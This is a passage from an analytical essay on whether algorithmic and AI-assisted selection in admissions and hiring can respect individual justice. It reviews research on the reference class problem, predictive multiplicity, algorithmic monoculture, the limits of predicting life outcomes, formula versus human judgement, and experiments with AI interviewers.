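This is the reference class problem. All three scores come from correct counts, but the counts don't determine which score the college should use. The last group resembles Ana most closely, but if one more of its members had finished, she would have been exactly on the cut-off. The other six carers lived nearby and all finished, but nobody should tell a seventh carer who lives nearby that she is certain to finish. The college can't solve the problem by requiring statistics about people exactly like Ana, because if it asked enough questions about her, nobody else would match.

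Groups can also overlap without one containing the other. Suppose 20 of the 50 lived far away and four of those 20 finished, a rate of 0.20. Ana belongs both to the carers, whose rate is 0.70, and to the distant trainees, whose rate is 0.20. The only people in both groups are the four in the last row. A classifier that weights each answer separately can use data from more than those four people, but only by assuming that distance makes the same difference to carers as to everyone else.

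In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the problem arises not only when people count frequencies but also when they treat a probability as a degree of belief or a tendency in the world, at least if their account of probability is detailed enough to guide decisions. He proposes treating every probability as conditional on a description. Then 0.30, 0.70 and 0.25 don't contradict each other, because each is conditional on a different description of Ana. He concedes that this doesn't tell anyone which probability to act on. The tutor has the same problem even if she doesn't count frequencies, because her estimate will also depend on whether she has the caring or the long journey in mind.

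### Whether one person has a true probability

Perhaps Ana has a chance of her own, and the college is estimating it badly. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) examines whether that idea makes sense. He divides theories of probability into "groupist" ones, which treat probability as a feature of groups, and "individualist" ones, which assign it to single events. He then tries to derive each kind of probability from the other.

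Starting from groups leads back to the reference class problem, in which a person's risk depends on which background facts the statistician chooses. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) reports that Dawid later called this an obvious difficulty. One possible reply is that each person has a risk of their own. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) defines group risk as the average of these individual risks, but adds that outcomes can't fully determine them.

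Each of the 50 trainees may have had a 0.30 chance of finishing, or 15 may have been bound to finish and 35 bound to drop out, for reasons nobody recorded. Either would be consistent with 15 finishers. Collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't help, because each trainee takes the course only once, and drawing people at random from a population in which 30 per cent are bound to finish produces the same pattern as giving everyone a 0.30 chance. So the college can't tell from its records whether 0.30 describes Ana or only the group.

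Dawid then starts from individual risks and asks what they would imply about frequencies in groups. This works better and seems to lead to essentially unique values, but the values depend on what information is specified, and usually nobody can compute them. On this view, a classifier given only Ana's answers and a tutor who also knows about her new shifts can assign different probabilities without either being mistaken. Dawid concludes that the concept of individual risk remains deeply problematic but can still be useful. One of his examples is Angelina Jolie, who had a preventive double mastectomy after doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87 per cent. She wrote that the risk differs from woman to woman, but she could decide on surgery without settling exactly what the 87 per cent described.

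If Dawid is right, Ana can't just complain that the college missed her true probability, because there may be no such number apart from some body of information. The college shouldn't present 0.30 as a fact about her, like her height. She can still object that it chose the wrong information, and whether it should have asked about her shifts depends partly on what it owes her. Individual justice doesn't depend on a true probability either, because it involves considering her qualities and circumstances, which exist whether or not they determine a number.

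### Making conflicting forecasts agree

If the college can't find a true probability, it might at least get competing forecasts to agree. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) reviews several ways to do this. (A Rashomon set is a collection of models that are all about as accurate as the best one.) Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein proposed one in 2023, which is to find the people on whom two models strongly disagree and use the records to correct the models' predictions for those people.

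Suppose one model gives Ana a 0.70 chance of finishing and another gives her 0.25, and the college finds 100 past trainees on whom the models disagreed in the same way. If 40 of them finished, the first model's predictions for this group were too high on average and the second's were too low. Changing both predictions to 0.40 for the group makes both models more accurate and ends their disagreement about it. The college can then look for the next group on which they conflict. Substantial disagreement about a large enough group is therefore evidence that at least one model can be improved, so two developers with the same data don't have to accept their disagreement.

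The same review describes a method by Du, Ngo and Wu (2024) that adjusts scores to be accurate on average in many overlapping groups at once. Among carers who score 0.40, about 40 per cent should finish, and the same should hold among people who live far away. The college then doesn't have to choose between Ana's two groups, provided each contains enough people to check.

These methods help a college make better forecasts, but they don't bring it any closer to individual justice. Ana's new score of 0.40 is the average for 100 strangers whose only special connection with her is that two models disagreed about them. The corrected models may still give her different results. If the college stops adjusting when their scores are within 0.02 of each other, one may give her 0.49 and the other 0.51.

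### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two yes-or-no classifiers can be equally accurate and still disagree about many people. This is called predictive multiplicity. Suppose each classifier is right about 800 of 1,000 applicants, an accuracy of 80 per cent. They never disagree if they make the same 200 mistakes, but they disagree about 400 people if they have no mistakes in common, because each mistake is then about someone the other classifier got right.

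Real pairs of models usually disagree much less often than the maximum. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) cites a result about models that differ only in some random element of their training. If their probabilities are accurate on average, two of these models should disagree about as often as each makes mistakes. Two models that are each wrong 20 per cent of the time would therefore disagree on about 200 applicants in 1,000. Models that developers train on different records could disagree more.

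Lockfisch and colleagues tested this kind of instability on medical images. For each combination of a dataset and a type of neural network, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. The share of images whose diagnosis depended on the choice of model was 1.2 per cent for one type of network on blood cells and 50 per cent for another on breast ultrasound scans, which were fewer and harder to classify. On the breast scans, the accuracy of supposedly equivalent models differed by as much as 16 per cent, yet statistical tests couldn't show that any model was better. Models may therefore be called equally accurate simply because there isn't enough data to tell them apart.

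The rate also depends on how many models researchers compare. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) compares more than two million simple decision trees of similar accuracy on data connected with COMPAS, the risk program used in sentencing Eric Loomis. About 52 per cent of people received at least one conflicting prediction, but a single tree that differed from the rest was enough to put someone in that group.

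Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore also define a conflict ratio, the share of models that make the minority prediction. If 350 of 500 models predict that Ana will drop out and 150 predict that she will finish, her ratio is 150 divided by 500, or 0.30. (The ratio matches her original score only by coincidence, since it counts models and not trainees.) The highest possible ratio is 0.50, when the models split evenly. In their experiments, varying the training records as well as the settings revealed far more of the conflicts, and a few hundred models were often enough. They recommend that institutions refer people with high ratios to human reviewers.

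A college that followed this advice would learn, with little effort, that its decisions about some applicants depend on little more than which model it happened to install. It would then struggle to defend refusing those applicants without reading their files. But a low ratio doesn't guarantee that a decision is right. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that every model got wrong. All 500 of the college's models might likewise count Ana's "yes" about leaving a course against her, because the form didn't record the bankruptcy, and comparing the models wouldn't reveal that omission.

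### Whether an arbitrary refusal wrongs anyone

Someone rejected because a college used one model rather than another might call the decision arbitrary. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that arbitrariness on its own usually wrongs nobody. They think a job applicant who complains of it most plausibly means that the employer's method serves the employer's own aims badly. But employers don't owe it to applicants to pursue those aims efficiently. An employer that interviewed only people in purple shoelaces would be foolish, but on this view it wouldn't wrong the people it ignored. It would wrong them if it had promised to use other criteria or if it chose by race, but because of the broken promise or the discrimination, not the arbitrariness.

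In one of Creel and Hellman's examples, ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. One model selects all of them except Juan, and another selects all of them except Alice. Each model makes one mistake, so the employer has no reason of its own to prefer either. Creel and Hellman think that choosing one model over the other doesn't, by itself, wrong the person who loses out.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach disagree. They hold that arbitrary decisions are always wrong to some extent, even when private companies make them, although other considerations can outweigh the wrong. They also think public institutions have special obligations here, which seems right for a public college, since it isn't free to hand out places as it likes. Still, someone has to choose between tied models, and no choice would be less arbitrary than another. Ana could reasonably demand, at most, that the college notice when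 her result depends on the choice and look at her case more closely.

Creel and Hellman do object when the same system, or several systems trained on the same data, shuts a person out of a whole sector. Losing access to most jobs or loans is a serious harm, and those who cause it need a justification, which they lack if the system is arbitrary. Even if the system serves employers well, its usefulness to them might not outweigh what the excluded person loses. Creel and Hellman propose choosing at random among good models for each decision, which is a form of lottery.

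### Repeated rejection by shared systems

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, used records from pymetrics, a company that assessed job applicants through online games, to check whether this happens. The records covered about 3.4 million people and 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. It stored each applicant's results for 330 days and reused them if the applicant applied for another job. On average, the models classed 41.8 per cent of applications as not recommended, and employers rarely considered those applicants further.

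Of the people who applied for four jobs, 10 per cent received a negative recommendation for all four. Of those who applied for ten, 4 per cent received one for all ten. These rates are well above chance. If recommendations were independent and negative at the average rate, roughly 3 per cent of people would receive a negative recommendation for all four jobs, and roughly 2 in 10,000 for all ten.

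But some of the excess over chance may reflect real differences between applicants, because employers who shared no software would still tend to reject the same people if they agreed about who could do the work. Bommasani and colleagues support their comparison with an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The companies' rejections followed the pattern of independent decisions, but Kline's team had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in ability that could have led employers to agree.

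The data also include very few applicants who were scored by the same model at two companies, the situation that worries Creel and Hellman most, although different companies shared 42 of the models. When Bommasani and colleagues had a random sample of applicants scored by 495 models, every one of the 939 people with usable results got a positive recommendation from at least 52, though a recommendation only made it likely that a recruiter would consider them. Someone who applied for only a few jobs could still be rejected by every model. In a simulation in which people applied for jobs related to those they had sought, they needed 25 applications to bring that risk below 1 in 1,000, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

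In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that sharing a system excludes more people. Suppose three people apply to two firms, each with one job. If both firms rank Ana first, Ben second and Carla third, one firm hires Ana and the other hires Ben, because Ana is no longer available. If the firms rank them differently, two people still get jobs and one doesn't. With a fixed number of jobs, sharing a system changes who is left out but not how many. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one shared system than in many separate ones. But they think several independent systems can together choose better candidates than one, although a single system that combined them might do as well.

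The argument about numbers is convincing, and it undermines the idea that varied systems would exclude fewer people overall. It matters less to Allison's concern that people need somewhere to present themselves differently. Whether Ana can do so depends on whether every selector holds the same fact against her, not on how many places there are. Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether a shared system would leave the same people jobless year after year, and reply that any decent system would respond to new qualifications and recent work. Ana could gain more of both, but neither would change her answer to the question about leaving a course.

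## How well outcomes can be predicted, and how human selectors compare

The college rejected Ana because it expects people with low scores to drop out. Whether it should rely on that expectation depends partly on how well anyone can predict such outcomes, and partly on whether a tutor would have predicted them better, which researchers have tested many times.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017 hundreds of researchers entered a contest to predict how children's and families' lives would turn out (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The data came from a long-running study of families who had a child in a large US city around 2000. Interviewers had questioned parents, teachers and eventually the children, and had tested and measured the children at home. The contestants received 12,942 variables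 on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine. For half of the families they also received six outcomes recorded when the child was 15, and they had to predict the same outcomes for the rest. In the end 160 teams submitted valid entries.

The organisers compared each entry with the crudest possible prediction, which is to guess the average for everybody:

R² = 1 − (sum of the entry's squared errors) / (sum of the squared errors from guessing the average).

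A perfect entry gets a score of 1, and one that predicts no better than guessing the average gets 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for the child's school grades and for material hardship, such as trouble paying bills. They scored about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes: the child's grit (perseverance), whether the family was evicted, whether the child's main carer was laid off, and whether that carer took part in job training.

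Models with R² values this low predict a child's grade only slightly better than guessing the average. If guessing the average is typically off by 10 marks, a model with an R² of 0.2 is typically off by about 8.9 marks, and one with an R² of 0.05 by about 9.7.

Most of the 12,942 variables added little. An expert chose four of them for a simple model: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. This model did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many others. The entries' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so agreement between models was not evidence that they were right. The largest errors were on children with unusually high or low grades and on families that did suffer an eviction or a layoff, the families a school or a housing office would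 most want a warning about.

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026), Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes, because the earlier six might have been an unlucky choice. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. A few outcomes were much easier to predict, including household income (0.53), the child's height (0.62) and whether the child's biological parents were married to each other (0.63).

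Cantrell and colleagues also compared each chosen model with a simpler one that used a single variable. The median improvement in R² was 0.01, and even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes it was only 0.06. The improvement was larger for height at 15, but a model with just two variables, the child's sex and their height for their age at nine, predicted it almost as well as the chosen model did.

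These results don't transfer directly to admissions. The college is predicting what Ana will do over the next year, rather than what a nine-year-old will be doing at 15, and it can ask her questions that nobody asked those families. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and half of the available families, and they leave open how well newer methods would do. Other data may also help. According to *Large language models predict cognition and education*, models given essays by people born in Britain in 1958 came close to or beat expert assessments and genetic data. But using thousands of variables made little difference in predicting outcomes for those families, even though a vendor may cite the number of variables as the reason its software can predict people's futures.

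### Why the predictions failed

*Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024), which introduces a similar contest to predict who will have children, lists three explanations researchers gave for the Challenge's results. Scientists may understand child development less well than they thought, the outcomes may be inherently unpredictable, or a few thousand families may be too few for machine learning to find the patterns that exist.

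An algorithm can make mistakes because it has too few records to find the best rule for the information it has. This is called learning error, and a college can reduce it by collecting more records. Irreducible error is what would remain even with the best possible rule for that information. For example, if a trainee finishes because a friend lends her the bus fare in February, records on a million other trainees won't help a college predict this from her answers in September.

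Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, looked for both kinds of error by talking to 40 families from the study. According to the 2023 preprint, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, they used the Challenge's results to choose especially informative families, including children whose outcomes an algorithm had predicted badly. A team of 16 researchers then held 114 long interviews with 73 people. The method resembles what Ana wants from the college, since the researchers went back to people the model had got wrong and asked what had happened. But they asked after the event, when families could say which incidents had mattered, whereas a tutor who interviews Ana in September has to guess which of the things she mentions will matter by June.

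Irreducible error depends on which facts are collected, so asking a new question can reduce it. Cantrell and colleagues cite an example from the contest to predict who would have children, by birth or adoption. Predictions based on a small survey were more accurate than those based on a much larger set of official records, largely because the survey included a question about whether people intended to have a child. A college might likewise learn more by asking applicants about their plans than by obtaining another 10,000 old files.

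*Predictability of Complex Systems*, a 2025 review, adds two causes: the long gap between the data and the outcomes, during which unrecorded shocks occur, and outcomes that are rare or badly measured. It also warns that some predictions look better than they are. A scientist's h-index, a count based on how often other researchers cite their papers, is fairly easy to forecast, but mainly because each year's figure includes the previous year's. A university that hired by such a forecast could report high accuracy while learning little about what the candidate would discover next.

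### What a correlation of 0.42 means for applicants

Psychologists who study selection usually report a validity coefficient, which is the correlation between people's scores at selection and how they later perform. It is 0 if the two have no straight-line relationship, and 1 if they rise together in a perfect straight line. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in performance that the scores account for, so if the coefficient is 0.42, the scores account for about 18 per cent of the variation.

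On this scale, the Challenge's best R² of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. Sociologists found that result sobering, but few hiring methods predict outcomes as well.

Both reactions make sense, as an example with 200 applicants shows. Suppose half of them would do well on a course, and a college admits the 100 with the highest scores. If the scores had no predictive value, about 50 of those admitted would do well. With a validity of 0.42, and assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 64 would. The college has made a worthwhile gain of about 14 good students, but about 36 of the 100 applicants it refused would also have done well.

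Estimating a validity coefficient is difficult because an employer can compare scores with performance only for the people it hired. Most of them had high scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers the observed correlation. A test that correlates 0.50 with performance among all applicants correlates only about 0.33 among the better-scoring half. Psychologists call this range restriction and correct for it by raising their estimates.

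Earlier statistical corrections may have raised the estimates of how well selection methods predict job performance too far. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) discusses the consequences of flaws that the team had found in those corrections. In the revised estimates, structured interviews, which ask every candidate the same job-related questions, have a correlation of 0.42 with job performance. The estimate for tests of cognitive ability fell to 0.31, and the one for unstructured interviews is 0.19. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, published by SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, describes the revision as a challenge to 50 years of research, since many psychologists had ranked cognitive tests first. Some of them still think the revision is premature, because it depends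 on judgements about when to apply a correction.

Structured interviews account for 18 per cent of the variation in performance, compared with under 4 per cent for unstructured ones. This gap matters for individual justice because the unstructured interview, in which the tutor can follow the conversation wherever Ana takes it, seems to adapt most fully to the person. Ana can still mention the bankruptcy in a structured interview, and if every applicant who left a course early has to say why, Ben gets the same chance to explain.

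### Combining the evidence by formula or by judgement

In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) compared how well people and formulas turn information such as test scores, school records and interview notes into decisions. They collected 17 studies containing 25 samples, with predictions for more than 2,000 workers and several hundred students. In each study, experts had combined information about applicants in their heads, and researchers had combined such information by a fixed rule. The rule used only information the experts could see, and in many cases the experts had more.

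The table gives the average correlations. The last two columns convert them, again assuming bell curves, into how often the higher-rated of two randomly chosen people would do better. A coin toss would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| What the selectors wanted to predict | Formula | Human judgement | Right about a pair: formula | Right about a pair: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 | 65% | 59% |
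| Promotion and advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 | 64% | 62% |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 | 60% | 55% |
| College grades | 0.58 | 0.48 | 70% | 66% |
| Other academic results, such as finishing a degree | 0.47 | 0.46 | 66% | 65% |

Kuncel and colleagues describe the formula's advantage over human selectors in predicting job performance as an improvement of more than 50 per cent, which is correct for the correlations. Given pairs of candidates, the formula picks the better performer about six more times in 100 than human selectors do. That gain adds up for an employer who hires thousands of people, but it is small for any single comparison.

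The evidence is also thinner than it looks in the table. The human figure in the last row comes from only 161 students, and the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes under the strictest statistical adjustment, although it never reversed. Results also varied between studies. In a 1964 study of 38 students, teachers' ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with later achievement, compared with only 0.54 for the formula. The study closest to what Ana's college wants to know, from 1957, found that the formula predicted whether students stayed on better than the academic staff did, with a correlation of 0.50 against 0.42.

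Kuncel and colleagues attribute the overall pattern to judges' inconsistency. A tutor might give attendance great weight in Ana's file and hardly any in Ben's. A formula fitted to a judge's own past ratings applies her average weights every time, and it typically predicts better than she does. Researchers have also looked for insight in experts' judgements that a simple weighted sum would miss, and have usually found little or none.

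Defenders of individual justice want a tutor to change the weight of a fact to suit the person, but doing this seems to make her predictions worse on average. Averages can still hide rare successes. Suppose that five applicants in 1,000 have something like the bankruptcy in their files, and that the tutor recognises its importance every time while the formula never reflects it. This raises her accuracy by half a percentage point. But if she is tired on Friday afternoons, she will lose more than that on other applicants, and a researcher looking at the totals will conclude that she had no special insight.

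A formula also does not have to be derived from other people's records. Kuncel and colleagues count a method as mechanical even if it gives every rating equal weight or uses weights that experts chose in advance. They think people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it. The college could therefore have a tutor interview Ana, hear about the bankruptcy and rate her commitment with that in mind. It would then add this rating to her other marks by a rule fixed beforehand. The tutor would still be generalising in deciding what the bankruptcy meant, but the procedure would address much of Ana's objection to fixed inputs and limit the tutor's freedom to count the same fact differently for different people.

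### Managers who overruled a hiring test

In most of these comparisons the formula and the expert worked separately. Employers more often give managers a score and let them decide. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that did this for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in a long online questionnaire about their skills, personality and how they would handle situations at work. A company had matched earlier workers' answers with their later performance, and used this to rate new applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the colour but could hire whom they liked.

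The data covered nearly 266,000 hires, about a third of them made after the test was introduced. The main outcome was how long people stayed, which mattered to these firms because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. Different sites introduced the test at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare hires with and without it while allowing for differences between sites and hiring dates. People hired with the test stayed about 25 per cent longer.

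Hoffman and colleagues then looked at exceptions, where a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red one over a yellow or green one. Managers whose rate of exceptions was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 6 per cent less time. At firms that supplied figures on output per hour, they found no sign that these hires made up for leaving sooner by working faster. If managers had made exceptions because of something they learned in the interview, those who made more of them should have ended up with workers who were at least as good.

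Managers were not randomly assigned to make more or fewer exceptions. The data also did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because green applicants turned the job down. Hoffman and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at applicants whom a manager passed over but hired in a later month. Of these, green applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red one did. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed only about 4 per cent longer, a difference too uncertain to rely on.

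The results are evidence against the belief that managers can generally tell when the score is wrong. They don't show that every exception was a mistake, since a manager who made three good exceptions and seven bad ones would also have worse hires on average. They also don't show why managers made exceptions. One manager may have listened carefully and drawn the wrong conclusion, while another may have hired a friend's cousin, and only the first was trying to do individual justice. Hoffman and colleagues also caution that managers' impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

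### Experiments with AI interviewers

Until recently, hiring software mostly scored what applicants had submitted. It can now also conduct interviews, and several experiments have tested this with people applying for real jobs.

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, reports that the experiment itself included 67,056 eligible applications. Of these, 53,660 went directly to either a human or an AI interviewer, and the remaining applicants could choose between the two. The AI spoke to applicants aloud, said that it was an AI, and followed the same guide as the human recruiters while adapting its follow-up questions. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview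 and a standardised test.

Recruiters made offers to 8.70 per cent of applicants whom a person had interviewed and 9.73 per cent of those whom the AI had interviewed, or about ten more offers per 1,000 applicants. The company's recruiters had predicted the opposite. The proportion of all applicants who were still employed after a month was 17 per cent higher in the AI group. Much of that increase comes from the extra offers, but even among applicants who accepted an offer, those whom the AI had interviewed were 6 per cent more likely to start the job and 6 per cent more likely to be there a month later. The extra people hired don't seem to have been worse, and Jabarian and Henkel (2026), a revised version of the paper, reports no fall in the productivity of hired workers.

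They attribute the improvement to better information. The AI covered more of the required topics on average and varied less from one interview to the next, while still responding to what applicants said. One complication is that recruiters judged their own interviews in the human group and somebody else's conversation in the AI group, and this may have changed how they scored people. (After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company.)

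This experiment therefore tested whether software can interview applicants, not whether it should decide which ones to select. Half of Ana's complaint was that the inputs were fixed. Software that asks all 600 applicants why they left a course would partly address that, provided the person who reads the answers pays attention to them.

Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, tested how much AI interviews help recruiters choose candidates. They advertised four technical jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview, which 1,108 completed. They assigned each of those candidates at random to a recruiter who saw only the résumé and a score based on it, or to one who also saw a report on the AI interview. A hiring manager interviewed everyone on the shortlists without knowing which recruiter had chosen whom. The manager passed 46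 per cent of the candidates shortlisted with the report and 29 per cent of those shortlisted without it.

In a second experiment, 34,493 applicants for a junior engineering job were randomly assigned to the AI interview or the usual process. The pass rate among shortlisted candidates was 20 percentage points higher with the AI interview, but the standard error was 11.8 points, so the true difference could be zero. The AI's report seems to have helped partly by checking applicants' claims about their skills. About 21 per cent of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. A human expert who reviewed 60 recordings agreed with 96 per cent of the AI's ratings.

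Aka and colleagues, two of whom work at the company that sells the system, measured success by whether a manager liked the candidate in an interview, not by job performance. They also found a large burden on applicants, about three-quarters of whom never completed the 30-to-40-minute interview.

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct experimental comparison of human and machine judgement. The researchers advertised three technology jobs in the United States, received 3,296 applications, and invited most of the applicants to record answers to set questions with no interviewer present. Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool then scored the same 1,019 interviews. A year later, the researchers looked up the applicants' careers on LinkedIn. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting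 who had found a job and how senior it was. Shortlisting by the AI's scores instead of the recruiters' would also have raised the share of women on the shortlist by over 10 percentage points.

The recruiters' reported mistakes matter for individual justice as well as accuracy. Recruiters tended to let the first answer influence their marks for all the later ones, and their scores shifted with the time of day. If an applicant's third answer gets a low mark because her first was weak, or because it was late in the afternoon, the recruiter hasn't properly considered what she said. She isn't being judged on the particulars of her own case, even though nobody has generalised about her from other people.

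### The people nobody hired

All of these studies face the same problem Ana's college would face in checking its own decisions. Suppose it admits 30 of 60 applicants and 24 of them finish. It knows it was wrong about six of the people it admitted. But any number of the 30 it refused might have finished too, so it could have been right about anywhere from 24 to 54 of the 60 applicants. It can't find out how many without admitting some people it expects to fail.

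Researchers have found ways around this, but each has a limitation. Hoffman and colleagues used applicants whom a manager passed over at first but who were eventually hired. These applicants may have been better than those who were never hired. Avery and colleagues measured careers in general, so they could follow people whether or not they got the advertised job. But finding a job elsewhere depends on other employers' decisions. If most employers undervalue people who left a course early, a tool that also undervalues them will appear to predict success.

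The same problem affects outcomes that look more objective. Many of the studies that Kuncel and colleagues collected relied on supervisors' ratings, and a supervisor who dislikes an employee's accent may mark her down for as long as she works there. A selection method that predicts those ratings will have a higher validity coefficient than one that correctly predicts the quality of her work. Length of service is distorted in other ways. If a call centre changes its shifts at a day's notice, single parents will leave sooner, and a test designed to predict who stays will give them lower scores. The prediction would be accurate, but the centre could also keep more of these parents by changing how it schedules shifts.

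Part of Ana's complaint would remain even with a perfect measure of performance, because a college can be right about her for reasons that have nothing to do with her. But the comparisons do weaken a common argument for preferring a tutor, that someone who looks closely at an applicant will understand her better and so make fewer mistakes. On the evidence from hiring, this is usually false when the assessor combines the information mentally. Anyone who wants a tutor to decide will probably have to accept somewhat more mistakes for the sake of whatever else a tutor provides, or limit the tutor to the parts of the job that people do well.

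### How applicants feel about it

A tutor might give applicants the feeling of having had a hearing. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments in which people judged imaginary decisions by algorithms, in settings such as loans and insurance. Participants raised several of the objections that philosophers make, including that the algorithm generalised from other people and that being treated this way was undignified. The kind of explanation they were given for a decision, such as a description of similar past cases, made a difference mainly when they could compare several kinds.

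In *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) suggested that such reactions arise because people find algorithms reductive, expecting them to leave out qualities and circumstances that are hard to put into numbers. In four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a fifth experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation, participants thought personnel decisions less fair when an algorithm made them than when a person made identical ones. They also assumed that the algorithm had used less accurate information.

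Part of this reaction depends on a belief that can be checked, that a manager's overall impression is more accurate than a formula. If Kuncel and colleagues are right, this belief is usually mistaken, and people who hold it might change their minds if they saw the figures. Another part is harder to dismiss, because Ana is right that nobody asked her about March 2024, and better statistics on other applicants wouldn't change that.

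In newer experiments by Avery and colleagues, applicants seem to have minded talking to nobody more than being evaluated by software. The researchers asked 606 people with suitable skills to imagine being invited to interview for one of their technology jobs. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated the fairness of a live online interview at 7.84 on average and of a recorded one at 6.64. Among real applicants, only 40 per cent of those invited to record answers did so, while 68 per cent attended a live interview and 85 per cent of a comparison group with no interview confirmed that they were still interested. Among those asked to record answers, completion was only 3 percentage points lower when an AI rather than a person would evaluate them, a gap that could easily be chance. The recorded format also made people think that the employer had invited more competitors, which put some of them off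 for reasons unrelated to fairness.

Applicants in Jabarian and Henkel's study, who could talk with an AI interviewer, reacted differently. They rated the AI interviews as less natural than human ones but otherwise about as good, and 3.30 per cent reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98 per cent of those interviewed by a person. When applicants could choose, 78 per cent chose the AI. Those who chose it had lower test scores on average, so some may have hoped for an easier interview. They also all knew that a human recruiter would make the decision, so their choice is weak evidence of how they would feel if software rejected them.

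Such reports are evidence about justice because applicants can often tell what went wrong. They know which facts about themselves they had no chance to mention, and a selector who never asks cannot know this. On some accounts the feeling also matters in itself. Allison is concerned with people's control over how others understand them, and someone who feels unseen after every application may be losing that control.

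But people can be mistaken about whether they were wronged. Applicants' feelings may depend on whether they got an offer rather than on how carefully they were considered. In Avery's experiment, women who would have done better with the AI's scores were less likely than men to complete the recorded interview. It is also easy to make people feel well treated. The college could let its classifier make every decision, then have a tutor ring each refused applicant and listen sympathetically for ten minutes without changing anything. Ana might well think that somebody had considered her case.

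## Whether language models that read whole applications change the argument

Binns's argument concerns classifiers, whose developers decide in advance which facts about an applicant can count. A language model doesn't need those facts chosen in advance. Its developers train it on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, then train it further to follow instructions. A college can give it a description of the course together with Ana's form, her transcript and a letter in her own words, and request a score out of 100 with reasons. The college can also use the model to ask her questions first. It doesn't have to supply records of past trainees.

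Suppose Ana explains in her letter what the form left out. She was caring for her aunt during the year missing from her work history, a bankruptcy ended her earlier course, and she will soon move to day shifts. The model generates a question about who will look after her aunt during the course, and Ana replies that a cousin has moved in. The model returns a score of 70, with a note that the earlier course closed through no fault of hers and that the reason for the career gap no longer applies.

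### The case that this meets the objection to fixed inputs

Nobody at the college had thought to ask about cousins. The classifier had the date, March 2024, but could not connect it with a bankruptcy. A language model can use both facts. An applicant with another unusual history also doesn't have to wait for the college to add a box to the form.

Kidder, D'Cruz and Varshney (2024), in *Empathy and the Right to Be an Exception*, discuss almost the same case. An employer rejects a candidate because of a gap in her work history, and she explains that she was caring for a terminally ill parent. When they gave this case to GPT-4, which developers have long since replaced, its answer leaned towards reconsidering her. They conclude that a capable enough model could honour the right to be an exception if that right is only a right to make one's case and have the details taken into account. The exchange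 shows that this is possible, but a single test with an imaginary candidate doesn't show that a college could rely on a model to do it.

A college can also lose the advantage of reading whole applications by reducing them to a fixed set of measures. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) used a language model to convert each of 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy into 216 measures, such as the length of an applicant's public service. That is sensible for a statistical study, but if a college passed such measures to a classifier and discarded the letters, it would again overlook the bankruptcy unless one of the measures happened to cover it. A strict marking scheme could have the same effect, so whether the inputs are fixed depends on how the college uses the model.

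### How well language models score applications

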